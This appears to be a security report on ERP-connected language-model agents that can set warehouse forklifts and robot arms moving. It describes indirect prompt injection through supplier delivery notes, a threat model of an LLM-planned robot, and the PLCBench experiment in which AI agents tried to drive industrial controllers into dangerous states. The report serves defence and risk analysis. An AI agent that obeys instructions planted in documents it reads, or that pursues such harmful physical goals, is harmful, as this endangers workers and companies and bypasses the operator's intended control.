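# Security risks of language models that have ERP access and can move machinery

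## How can a language model in an ERP system move a forklift or a robot arm?

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software holds a company's shared record of its orders, stock, suppliers, purchases and finance. Large manufacturers and retailers run much of their daily business on it. ERP vendors are now adding agents, which are language models (AI that reads and writes text) that choose and carry out actions through other programs. *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 SAP, one of the largest ERP vendors, announced 40 assistants and 300 agents from itself and its partners.

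SAP's examples were office tasks, such as closing the books and monitoring supplier risk. But warehouse work also starts from an order record in the ERP system, and in a growing number of warehouses machines do part of that work. An agent that can change the record, or act on it, can therefore cause a forklift or a robot arm to move, and so can a person who misleads the agent.

### From a customer order to a moving forklift

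Suppose a customer orders a pallet of pump parts. A clerk or a web shop enters the order in the ERP system. The system checks the stock, sets a delivery date and sends a delivery request that lists the item, quantity, customer and date.

The request goes to the warehouse management system (WMS), which *Agentic WMS* (Mello, 2026) defines as the software that manages and controls the movement of products inside a warehouse. Some companies buy the WMS separately, and others use one built into their ERP system. The WMS selects a pallet and its destination, then writes a transport task, such as "bring pallet 7 from its rack to loading bay 12".

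The fleet manager, the program that assigns transport tasks to automated vehicles and controls their traffic, receives this task. It picks a free forklift, calculates a route and sends the forklift an order listing the points to pass and the actions to perform there, such as picking up a load. The machine controller on board works out where the forklift is, turns the next stretch of the route into commands for steering, speed and fork height, and sends them to the motors many times a second. The safety layer, which consists of certified sensors and brakes, can stop the forklift whatever order it has received.

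Once the pallet is in the bay, the forklift sends a completion signal back up the chain, the WMS confirms the task, and the ERP system books the goods out. A robot arm fits into the same chain. The WMS sends a request for six boxes from pallet 7, and a controller beside the arm plans the joint movements needed to fetch them.

Companies have run this chain on fixed rules for years, without a language model. The agent joins it as another user of the software at the top. A language model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the details, such as "create transport task, pallet 7, bay 12". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function with the agent's access rights, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then chooses its next step.

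*Building an Agentic Warehouse Management System* (Mello, 2026) demonstrates this pattern with an agent that decides whether the warehouse should replenish an item. A program that Mello calls the runner works through the agent's plan one task at a time. For each task, it gives the model only the tools that belong to that task and stores the result. The model cannot call a function that the runner has not offered, so the choice of tools limits what it can do.

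Once a transport task exists, the programs further down normally treat it alike, whether a clerk, a fixed rule or an agent created it.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers who protect factories sort computers by how close they are to the physical process, usually with the six-level Purdue model. The first two columns of the table follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other government bodies. The placements in the third column are approximate because sites differ.

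| Level | What belongs there | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | ERP system, agent, often the WMS |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Fleet manager, sometimes the WMS |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or cell | Operator's screen for a robot-arm cell |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller of a forklift or an arm |
| 0 | Sensors, motors and other field devices | Wheels, forks, grippers, laser scanners |

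Levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model contain operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Levels 4 and 5 contain ordinary business IT, and Packt's textbook chapter *The Purdue model for industrial control systems* places ERP systems there. A buffer zone separates IT from OT. The example firewall rules in OT Security Notes' *Purdue Model* (2026) let selected data cross the buffer zone but deny every inbound connection from IT to OT.

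Under such rules, an agent at level 4 cannot open a connection to a forklift, but it can still influence the forklift's motors by submitting a legitimate request that each program on the way down makes more specific. A warehouse that fills customer orders automatically has to let transport tasks cross the boundary. Even if the fleet manager fetches its tasks from a server in the buffer zone, so that no connection opens from above, the content of those tasks still comes from above. A firewall can check which computers are communicating and over which channel, but it cannot use a rule about connections to establish whether pallet 7 should go to bay 12.

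According to CISA, language models are typically at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data sent up from the OT network. Agents that send tasks to robots add traffic down to that network.

### Three degrees of authority

How dangerous a misled model can be depends on how much of the movement it decides. A model with **task authority** chooses which pallet the machines handle, which bay they use and in what sequence they work, while other software works out the rest. A model with **route authority** also chooses the path, or the exact position a machine must reach, as map coordinates or as the point where a gripper closes. A model with **motion authority** sets speed, steering or joint angles itself.

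A model with only task authority can trigger only movements that the fleet manager can plan, whereas a model with motion authority may send a wrong number straight to the motors. Task authority still lets a model send the wrong pallet to the wrong place, even if the forklift drives flawlessly.

The robot links that ERP vendors now describe give the business agent task authority, but research systems have gone further. In *LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a large model takes a manager's request, for example to check the shelves for free space, and splits it into subtasks in plain language. A small language model assigned to each robot then finds the matching function in that robot's programming interface, extracts the values it needs and writes the code that calls it. Du and colleagues tested this on mobile robots in a simulated warehouse. They replaced their earlier design, in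 which one central model wrote the code for every robot, because its success rate fell as the number of robots rose from one to five. The new design gives language models route authority, plus as much motion authority as the robot's functions allow.

### How the orders travel

Many fleet managers communicate with vehicles through VDA 5050, an interface that the German carmakers' association VDA developed with the machine builders' association VDMA. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines an order as a chain of nodes (points on the map) and edges (the stretches between them). A node can have a position in metres and an angle, and an edge can have a maximum speed in metres per second. Whoever writes the order therefore has route authority and can also limit the vehicle's speed.

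The fleet manager marks each node and edge as released or not yet released. A vehicle drives the released part and stops at the last released node unless an extension arrives. The fleet manager cannot change the released part, because radio messages can get lost and it has to assume that the vehicle has already driven that part. It can send a command to cancel the order, but VDA considers this unreliable because that message can also get lost. A vehicle that loses its connection keeps its order and completes the released part. The longer the released part is, the farther a vehicle can drive on a wrong order.

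Vehicles must reject an order if the message has a faulty format or if it specifies a lift higher than the mast allows, a point the vehicle cannot reach or an unknown map. These checks only test whether the vehicle can carry out the order. The order message has no dedicated field for who or what requested the trip, or why. VDA also leaves safety requirements, cybersecurity measures and interfaces to external IT systems outside the specification. The specification therefore sets no common standard for the link from an ERP system or WMS to the fleet manager, which an agent would use, and each operator or integrator has to secure that link separately.

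Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) released in April, lets vehicles plan part of their route. The fleet manager can now send zones with rules, such as closed areas, one-way routes and speed limits, and a more autonomous robot plans its own path between the given points.

Inside the robot, the messages are more detailed. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which small programs called nodes exchange data. These are different from the nodes in VDA 5050, which are points on a map. *Understanding ROS 2 topics*, part of the ROS 2 documentation, explains that nodes publish messages on named channels called topics and subscribe to the topics they need. TU Delft's *ROS core concepts* gives the example of a robot that follows a red ball. One node finds the ball in the camera image, another works out the steering direction, and a third converts that direction into commands for the wheels.

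The lowest step is often a topic named cmd_vel, short for "command velocity". An example in iRobot Education's *Moving the robot* publishes the same message to it 20 times a second to drive a small teaching robot straight ahead at 0.2 metres per second. The commercial platforms in Clearpath Robotics' *ROS 2 Platform API* also accept velocity commands on a topic with this name. A program that can publish to the topic can move the robot. The equivalent command for a robot arm is a list of joint angles and the times to reach them.

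### SAP's Embodied AI

SAP calls its link between agents and robots Embodied AI. SAP's *Embodied AI Agents & Robotics* describes a gateway service on SAP's cloud platform that connects business applications and agents with robots and their makers' software. The gateway accepts tasks from applications or agents and can connect to robots of any make. Users can reach the agents through Joule, SAP's chat assistant, and companies can build and connect their own agents.

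The partners are responsible for physical movement, sensing and hardware. SAP is responsible for determining what an observation means for the company and what should happen next. The SAP agent therefore has authority over tasks, and the robot maker's software controls the rest. Customers cannot switch the gateway on themselves, because it is available only indirectly, inside accounts that SAP manages.

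According to SAP, the gateway adds the location, order priority, safety constraints and applicable business rules to a Joule agent's task before sending it to the robot. The results then go back to the WMS and other applications. Both steps affect security, because a constraint taken from company records is only as reliable as those records, and the robot's report becomes data that an agent may read before its next decision.

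Some of the robots use their own learned models. Cyberwave, a start-up that works with SAP, trains vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produce robot motion. The AI model that controls the motion can therefore be separate from the one in the ERP system, although its instruction may have originated there. According to an announcement by the two companies in Robotics and Automation News, however, SAP's service translates tasks into "precise robot commands". That could mean task-level calls to Cyberwave's platform, which would fit SAP's own description, but it could also mean lower-level commands.

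SAP has reported on a series of projects with customers. Four of them show how far the link has come.

| Project | Robot and work | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Anigon, a humanoid robot from Aimbo, handles bins at three workstation layouts | A Bosch site in Europe, on beta and test systems |
| Martur Fompak, a maker of car seats | A wheeled humanoid removes materials | A live factory |
| Arçelik-LG, a manufacturing joint venture | A Unitree G1 humanoid scans barcodes and puts incoming goods into storage | Ongoing proof of concept; live or test systems not specified |
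| SAP, St. Leon-Rot | Robots fold boxes, pack them and prepare shipments | SAP's own live warehouse, as a proof of concept |

Aimbo trained and installed the robot at Bosch in ten working days, and SAP still describes the work as being in an exploration phase. The Arçelik-LG project is closest to the chain in the pump-parts order, because tasks from the WMS go through a separate fleet manager, made by FairConsult 24|7, before they reach the robot. The two accounts of the St. Leon-Rot project are both consistent with a trial in a working warehouse. The companies describe it as a successful deployment in their announcement in Robotics and Automation News, whereas SAP calls it a proof of concept and adds that Cyberwave checks tasks in a digital copy of the site before they run live.

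It is harder to tell how much a language model decided in each project. SAP says its AI selected and prioritised tasks in SAP's own warehouse, and that its agents selected tasks at BITZER, a refrigeration equipment maker that ran a similar pilot. For Bosch and Arçelik-LG, SAP describes tasks from the WMS with business information attached, which ordinary rules could produce. The performance figures come from SAP and its customers. SAP presents one of them, an improvement of up to five times in throughput and completed work orders at Martur Fompak, as an early finding.

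None of the four projects involves driving a forklift. SAP considers conventional mobile robots well suited to predictable, repetitive work and offers Embodied AI as an addition to them. But it lists as a partner KINEXON, whose software directs mixed fleets of mobile robots, automated vehicles and manually driven vehicles. KINEXON's chief executive speaks of using agents' reasoning to help plan material movements. An agent would most plausibly control a forklift through a WMS and a fleet manager, as in the pump-parts order.

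### Other vendors

In November 2025 another ERP vendor, IFS, presented a joint system with Boston Dynamics that links IFS's agents to autonomous inspection robots. IFS (2025) promotes the system as connecting sensing, decision and action from end to end. Forrester's *IFS's Industrial X Unleashed 2025* describes demonstrations in which the four-legged robot Spot detected overheating motors. IFS also introduced Loops, a platform meant to direct people, software workers and robots as one workforce. Techzine's *IFS gives industrial AI ecosystem leg up through partnerships* lists 1X Technologies, a maker of humanoid robots, among IFS's partners. A wrong order to Spot can do less damage than a wrong order to a forklift, because an inspection robot carries no pallets.

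*Slot new robot workers into your business workflows*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, lists IFS, SAP and Siemens among the companies that are connecting robots more closely to everyday operations, and argues that better robots alone will not get companies past the pilot stage. If that is right, companies are under commercial pressure to link business software and machines more closely.

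*Blue Yonder CEO on the future of supply chain AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Blue Yonder is developing small specialised models for inventory exceptions and for shortages in which the stock cannot cover every order. *Infios adds AI tools to warehouse management software* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a tool that finds blocked orders or misplaced stock and recommends a remedy to staff. The stated purpose of both is to solve stock problems, not to control robots, but deciding which customer gets the last pallet also determines which pallet moves. If the WMS turns that decision into a transport task without human review, the model has task authority over the forklifts, even if nobody bought it for that purpose. As Lagonsin describes the Infios tool, a member of staff still reviews the recommendation before anything is done.

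### Security, safety and prompt injection

In this report, safety is about whether equipment can injure people or damage property, and security is about whether information and the systems that hold it stay confidential, correct and available when somebody attacks them. CISA makes the same distinction. Either kind of problem can occur without the other, as with a worn forklift brake (safety) or a stolen price list (security). But when an agent can create movement orders, meaning any instructions that lead a machine to move, a security failure can become a safety failure.

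Prompt injection is the attack most specific to language models. An attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them. The injection is direct if the attacker types to the model, and indirect if the instructions are in material the model reads while working, such as a supplier's delivery note. The attack can work because a language model receives both instructions and data as text. Conventional software can keep the two separate. For example, a VDA 5050 order message has a description field for human readers, and VDA rules out using that field in any logical process. A sentence there should therefore have no effect on a vehicle, whereas the same sentence in a delivery note may affect what an agent does after reading it.

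### A fictional warehouse

The running example is a fictional warehouse that stores machine parts. One agent in its ERP system can read and write records, including master data, the lasting records that other processes rely on, such as the weight of an item or the load limit of a rack. The agent can also create transport tasks, but it has no tool for choosing a route or setting a speed, so it has only task authority over the machines.

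The warehouse has two robot arms that move boxes between pallets, and 20 automated forklifts under one fleet manager. Each forklift makes 15 movements an hour for 20 hours a day, so the fleet makes 6,000 movements a day, or one every 12 seconds while the warehouse is running. The warehouse buys from 300 suppliers, who send order confirmations, delivery notes and invoices. The agent's tasks include reading these documents.

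## Why is such a system a valuable target, and have its parts been attacked?

The agent in the fictional warehouse can look up what a customer pays for pump parts, change their recorded weight, and send a forklift to fetch them. Companies usually split such rights among several people. For example, a sales clerk can see prices but cannot create a transport task, and a shift leader can send a forklift to any rack but has no access to a supplier's bank details. At such a company, an outsider would have to deceive several employees or break into several accounts to misuse all of these rights.

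An agent tends to collect access rights because it is useful for finishing jobs that cross departments. When a delivery arrives ten boxes short, the agent has to read the supplier's note, correct the stock record and have a replacement pallet brought from another rack. The simplest way to allow this is to give the agent one account with permission for all three tasks. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use all of that account's permissions.

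Connections between systems enlarge the attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) lists this among 26 technology-related weaknesses of highly automated warehouses, drawing on more than 40 specialists and five site visits. Two logistics companies told the researchers that the warehouse management system (WMS) application should isolate its database from the web interface, and that a vendor with direct access to the live database is a warning sign. An agent that works through the WMS's own functions complies with that advice because it never touches the database directly. But the application now accepts requests that the agent has written after reading outsiders' text, which weakens the isolation.

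### The confused deputy

Security researchers have long called this the **confused deputy** problem. An outsider with no access tricks a program that has legitimate access into using it on the outsider's behalf. The program, which is the deputy, has no reliable way to determine whom it is acting for.

Suppose a supplier's delivery note contains a line saying that all pallets of a certain pump must go to bay 12 for return. The agent reads the note, mistakes the line for an instruction and writes a tool call. The WMS accepts the call because it comes from the agent's account, which is allowed to create transport tasks. The fleet manager accepts the task because it comes from the WMS. These checks identify the account or program that made the request but don't trace the instruction back to the delivery note. The attacker would have gained nothing extra from a stolen password, and changing the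 agent's password afterwards would not help the company.

A conventional break-in takes more work than misleading an agent. Asahi Group's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) describes how an intruder reached the Japanese drinks maker's network through equipment at one of its sites, about ten days before the damage became visible. The company believes that the intruder exploited a password weakness to gain administrator rights in the main data centre, then explored its servers, mostly outside business hours. Each of those steps can leave traces that defenders could find. An attacker who misleads an agent can skip them, but the agent can do only what its rights allow, the model may not follow the instruction, and an attacker who only sends documents sees no result unless the agent sends something back.

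An attacker can also take over a program's identity. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes an attack through the software company ConnectWise. A group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state took over application identities, which are accounts used by programs rather than people, and used them to reach the systems of ConnectWise's customers. With an ERP agent's identity, an intruder could create transport tasks directly, without having to mislead a model. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI has urged companies to replace permanent machine credentials. Replacing them makes a stolen identity less useful, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on a false delivery note under its own valid identity.

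### Who can reach the agent, and what it can change

The warehouse's 300 suppliers each send three kinds of document, so 900 regular streams of outside text reach the agent. If five people at each supplier can edit those documents, 1,500 people outside the company can write something the agent will read. Customers can too, if the web shop lets them add remarks to their orders and the agent reads those orders. So can hauliers and the warehouse's own staff, because their notes end up in the same records.

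An attacker who is not one of these people only needs to take over a supplier's mailbox, and criminals can buy such access. In 2025, extortionists used hundreds and perhaps thousands of hijacked accounts at unrelated organisations to email executives at companies that use Oracle's business software. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, think the passwords probably came from stolen collections sold on underground forums.

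The risk of a hijacked mailbox grows with the number of suppliers. For a rough estimate, suppose that each of the 300 suppliers independently has a 1% chance per year of losing a mailbox to an intruder. The chance that all 300 escape is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the warehouse has about a 95% chance of receiving documents from at least one supplier with a hijacked mailbox during the year. Most such intruders would be after something else, such as payments, and would not know that an agent reads the documents. But the warehouse still cannot assume that a document from a known supplier is harmless.

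The agent has access to the ERP records and the tasks for 20 forklifts and two robot arms. A false transport task moves one pallet and would be one of 6,000 forklift movements that day. A false entry in the master data has a longer effect. If an attacker raises the recorded load limit of a rack, the WMS will use the new figure for every pallet it later stores there, with no further action by the attacker. Addresses, stock counts and order priorities also determine which pallets move and where they go, even though changing them is not a movement order.

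### What an attacker could want

The table lists five possible aims, what a misled agent would have to do for each, and what it could not supply.

| Aim | What the agent would have to do | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Read confidential records and put them into a message that leaves the company | A way to receive the message |
| Diversion of goods | Change a delivery address, or have a pallet brought to the wrong bay | Someone to collect the goods before staff notice |
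| Extortion by stoppage | Block orders, or falsify so many records that staff stop relying on them | A lasting hold on the system, or a credible threat to do it again |
| Sabotage | Falsify a weight or a load limit, or send goods where they cause damage | Knowledge of the site, and an order that the fleet manager can carry out |
| Injury | Cause a movement that endangers someone | A person in the wrong place, and a hazard that the safety layer does not cover |

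Theft is the easiest of these because it requires no machine and no accomplice on site, and criminals already have a business model for it. Ukhanov and colleagues explain that attackers who target applications full of sensitive data save the time they would otherwise spend working their way through a company's network. An ERP agent would suit such attackers for the same reason, if it can send messages outside the company.

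Diverting goods leaves a physical trail, because a truck has to come to the bay, and the driver, the paperwork and perhaps a camera image connect somebody to the theft. The agent still makes the theft easier, because it can change the order record and create a matching transport task so that the documents at the bay agree.

An attacker who wants to extort a company has to do more than cause one wrong movement, because staff can cancel a single odd task. Staff have a much harder problem if they learn that an unknown number of stock counts and weights are false, because the ERP records then no longer match what is in the warehouse. The company may stop its own machines until it knows which records are reliable.

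Sabotage and injury bring an ordinary criminal no direct income, so the culprit is more likely to be a state, a disgruntled insider or an extortionist who wants to show that a threat is serious. Both are also harder to cause through an agent with task authority, because the agent does not normally know where people are standing, and the forklift's scanners and brakes work regardless of the order. However, a laser scanner that looks for people cannot detect a wrong weight or load limit.

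### ERP software moved machines before language models

Business software has sent work to machines for decades, so it is fair to doubt that language models change much. The pump-parts order could reach the forklift without one. A fraudster could always place a false order in the web shop to make a forklift fetch a pallet, and an intruder who controlled the ERP server could always change a load limit. Most of the 26 weaknesses that Rodríguez García and colleagues list would exist without any AI, including software bugs, old systems, poor access controls and unreliable power. People can also be confused deputies, as when a clerk with legitimate payment rights pays a stranger's forged invoice.

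A language model gives people only the rights that the company has granted to the model's account. It does not make a forklift faster or stronger, and it leaves the safety layer in place. An attacker who already controls the ERP server does not need to mislead a model.

The model adds free text as an input. Older import software only stores a remark at the bottom of a delivery note, but an agent may act on it. Outside parties who could previously influence a quantity or a date can now try to influence any decision the agent makes. Later sections describe the routes they can use.

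The agent can also combine its tools in an order nobody planned. A fixed rule that creates a transport task when stock falls below 20 boxes will do only that, even if an attacker falsifies the stock count. An agent with ten functions can read a record, change another one and then create a task that fits the change. Engineers can test a fixed rule against all the cases it distinguishes, but they cannot test an agent on every sequence of tool calls and every wording that might trigger one. The same flexibility lets an agent go wrong even without an attacker.

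*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar change inside the machines. It describes industrial robots of the 1980s and 1990s as following predefined logic, which limited what they could do but made their behaviour predictable enough to design and validate systematically. Learning was added first to single components such as object recognition, then in policies that turn sensor data directly into actions. Since the 2020s, language models and similar large models have taken over planning and the interpretation of instructions. The fictional warehouse combines the earliest and latest stages of this history, because a language model directs forklifts that still follow fixed rules.

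Ma and colleagues also argue that an instruction can make sense in language and still be physically unsafe, because words leave out forces, friction and timing. For example, "bring pallet 7 to bay 12" can be unsafe if the pallet is badly stacked. The same risk exists when a fixed rule in the WMS writes the task, so it is a reason for caution with all automated movement, not just with language models.

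An agent may also reduce the effort an attack takes. Researchers who followed the 2025 attacks on SAP software thought that the intruders had advanced knowledge of SAP systems. Someone who writes to an agent in plain language may need much less, since the agent can already select the function that changes a weight or creates a task. And where many companies use the same vendor's agent, wording that works at one may work at several, whereas a con artist who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next.

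### Attacks on ERP systems

In 2025, attackers exploited serious flaws in business software from SAP and Oracle. Neither campaign relied on a language model, but they show that attackers already work to reach the records that warehouse tasks come from.

The SAP flaw was in Visual Composer, an optional tool on the NetWeaver platform that lets business staff build applications without writing code. Onapsis' *Active Exploitation of SAP Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2025-31324, SAP Security Note 3594142)* (2025) explains that the software did not check who was using its upload function, so anyone who could reach the server over the web could place a program on it without logging in. Onapsis, which sells security software for SAP systems, estimates that at least half of the SAP servers built on Java had the component installed and enabled. The flaw scored 10, the maximum on the usual severity scale.

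SAP released an emergency patch on 24 April 2025. Attackers had been inside some systems since March, and Onapsis traced their first probing to January. Cybersecurity Dive reported hundreds of confirmed compromises worldwide, including at manufacturers, utilities and oil and gas companies. It also described a second wave, in which other attackers used the hidden programs that the first intruders had left behind. A company that installed the patch but did not search its servers for these programs could therefore still be exposed.

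An intruder with this access had unrestricted use of the SAP database. According to Onapsis, the intruder could change financial records, corrupt business data, delete logs, shut SAP down and move on to connected systems. At a company with automated forklifts, the business data would include the weights, limits and orders used to set the forklifts' tasks. Neither Onapsis nor Cybersecurity Dive reports an intruder using this access to move goods or machines.

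The attackers who targeted Oracle's E-Business Suite wanted data. Ukhanov and colleagues at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant report that the exploitation began no later than 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and that there was suspicious activity from 10 July. The attackers saved malicious code in the application's own database, disguised as a document template, and triggered it with the preview function. They copied large amounts of data from some victims. At the end of September, executives began receiving emails demanding payment. Google's chief threat analyst told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign had probably affected dozens of organisations.

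### Stoppages at carmakers, breweries and warehouses

Attackers can halt physical work without sending commands to any machine. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, announced a cyber incident on 2 September 2025. JLR (2025) says it first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide. Production restarted in phases from 8 October, and the systems JLR worked to restore included those of its global parts warehouse. In the quarter to the end of September, JLR booked £196 million in cyber-related costs and its revenue was 24% lower than a year earlier. The planned end of older Jaguar models also reduced sales that quarter. Revenue was down by 39% in the following quarter, which JLR (2026) attributes largely to the incident because production returned to normal only in mid-November.

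The attack also harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many of them in the car industry's supply chain, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion. Wells (2025) gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, though the cost could be higher if the attack significantly affected operational technology. The £1.9 billion is a modelled estimate for the whole economy, so it is not comparable with the £196 million in JLR's accounts.

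At Asahi, ransomware encrypted several servers and some staff computers on the morning of 29 September 2025. Ransomware is malicious software that makes data unreadable so that the attacker can demand money to restore it. Four hours after the disruption began, Asahi disconnected its network and isolated the data centre, which made its business systems inaccessible. Staff handled orders and shipments by hand until electronic ordering resumed in early December, and delivery times returned to normal by February 2026. The soft-drinks subsidiary's revenue for October to December was around 70% of the previous year's. Jiji Press' *Asahi Group’s Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* (2026) puts the impact of the failure at nearly 40 billion yen.

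Askul, a Japanese online retailer of office and household goods, is closer to the fictional warehouse. On 19 October 2025, it discovered a ransomware attack that disrupted its automated logistics systems, orders and deliveries, according to ThaiCERT's *Askul Confirms Data Breach Affecting Over 700,000 Records Following Ransomware Attack* (2025), and partial operations returned only in early December. Askul stopped taking orders on all three of its shopping sites and cancelled shipments already under way. Several major retailers also had problems because they rely on Askul's logistics network, according to The Record's *Japanese retailer Askul halts online orders, shipments after ransomware attack*.

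JLR and Asahi shut down their own systems to keep the intruders from getting further. That was probably sensible, but it means an attacker can stop a company's operations by making it distrust its own systems. The same could happen after an attack on an agent. If managers at the fictional warehouse found ten false transport tasks and could not tell how many more there were, they might well stop all 20 forklifts while they checked.

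### Attacks on controllers and physical equipment

Cyberattacks that cause physical effects are rarer and have usually gone through the equipment's controllers. The best-known is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran by manipulating the controllers that set their speed. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as evidence that attackers who compromise control or protection functions can affect physical operations. It also cites a more recent report by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, on destructive activity that involved both IT systems and industrial devices.

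Zhou and colleagues tested how hard the last step is in their own experiment. The controllers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps, heaters or motors many times a second. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes, such as a heater and a set of linked water tanks. They then gave AI agents network access to a PLC and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank, but did not tell them how to communicate with it. A run counted as a success only if the agent kept the process in the dangerous state for 30 seconds.

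The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31%. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62 they changed a value that mattered to the process but did not reach the goal, often because the control program or a protective function counteracted the change. The five models ranged from 5 to 38 successes in 48 runs each, so the average understates what the strongest model could do. Once an agent had changed a relevant value, seeing more of the process raised its chance of reaching the goal from 44% to 64%.

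These agents belonged to the attacker, whereas the agent in the fictional warehouse belongs to the company and somebody misleads it. This difference affects how the numbers apply to forklifts. In *PLCBench*, write access alone often achieved little because a controller kept pulling the process back to its normal state. A fleet manager does not counteract a valid transport task in this way. It plans the route and avoids traffic, so the control software helps the attacker. But the attacker gets only an ordinary trip and has to find a harmful use for it.

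Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels through which companies control robots, so an attack may not start with the robot itself. A gateway such as SAP's, which connects business applications with many makes of robot, would be an obvious target for an attacker who wants to reach all of a company's robots at once.

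### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

Attackers have begun to use their own AI agents. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using autonomous AI tools against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The tools automate an intrusion from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. The Hacker News notes that human attackers still choose the targets and oversee the work. According to Constantin, the FBI describes attacks that combine several small configuration errors to gain administrator control.

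Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a company's defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but this had little effect. A count of ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November came to 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and professional testers.

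The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools, including at operators of critical infrastructure, but did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. According to CISA, the tools speed up known techniques and let attackers use them against more organisations at once. The documented cases fit that description. In several of the attacks connected with ConnectWise, the group went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Another group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

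For a company with an ERP agent, an attack's speed matters more than its novelty. Asahi's intruder was in the network for about ten days before the ransomware struck, which left far more time to notice the intrusion than three hours would. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI's advice is aimed particularly at organisations with online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers can reach. An ERP system that takes in documents from 300 suppliers fits that description.

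No account of these incidents describes the whole chain, in which someone misleads a language model in an ERP system and a machine moves as a result. The attack on Askul reached automated logistics, but it stopped work and involved no misled model. The ConnectWise intruders used the identities of legitimate programs, but the accounts mention no machinery. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. The WMS log would show an authorised account creating a valid task, and a VDA 5050 order has no dedicated field for who requested a trip or why. Unless the company also keeps the text that the agent read before it acted, investigators could easily mistake a misdirected pallet for a clerical error.

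## How does text or data from outside become a movement order?

A sentence in a delivery note can reach a forklift only through the agent, the WMS and the fleet manager, and at each handover the receiving program relies on what the previous one sent. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) examines similar handovers in a robot that uses a language model to plan its movements.

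### A threat model of one robot

Their study is a threat model, which is a systematic search of a system's design for places where an attacker could interfere. They did not test the design on a physical robot, but they based each attack chain on at least one published attack.

The design has a ground robot, a nearby computer called the edge server, and a language model that an outside company runs in the cloud. On the edge server, a user interface accepts the operator's task, and a vision encoder turns images and sensor data into a description of the scene. A prompt builder combines the task, the description, stored context and the safety rules into one text. The interaction manager sends this text to the model and receives a plan. The orchestrator converts the plan into commands and sends them to the robot by radio. A plan can include points to drive to and speeds, so this model has more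 authority than the agent in the fictional warehouse.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw two trust boundaries around components that the operator controls and protects, one around the edge server and one around the robot. The user, an external camera, outside services, the robot's surroundings and the cloud model are outside both. The researchers treat the model as an untrusted adviser because its plans can be unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it.

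Data crosses these boundaries at six points. The researchers checked each one against STRIDE, a standard checklist that covers false identities, altered data, actions that nobody can later prove, leaked information, blocked services and unauthorised rights. The table gives examples of what they found.

| Crossing | What passes | How it can lead to a harmful movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Someone submits a harmful task, or alters a status report so that the operator does not notice unsafe behaviour |
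| 2. Edge server and cloud model | Prompt out, plan back | An intruder replaces the plan, or the model itself plans top speed in a confined space |
| 3. External camera to edge server | Video | Someone swaps the video feed or puts misleading text in view |
| 4. Outside services to edge server or model | Maps, weather, reference texts | A service returns false data or hidden instructions |
| 5. Edge server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | An intruder repeats an old command that is no longer safe |
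| 6. Robot and its surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Someone places deceptive signs or falsifies the GPS signal |

The attackers in this threat model start without privileged access to any of the computers, but they can combine several crossings. They can also bypass the language model. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Most are in its wireless, app and cloud connections, and some of the ten let an attacker send the robot commands directly.

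### Three chains from an input to a movement

A malicious operator, or someone using an operator's account, can directly submit a task that conflicts with the robot's safety rules. The user interface checks the task's format but cannot judge the intent behind it. The prompt builder then puts the task into the same text as the safety rules. If the model gives the task priority over the rules, it may return a plan that takes the robot into a restricted area. The interaction manager forwards the plan, and the orchestrator looks up the matching robot functions and sends the commands.

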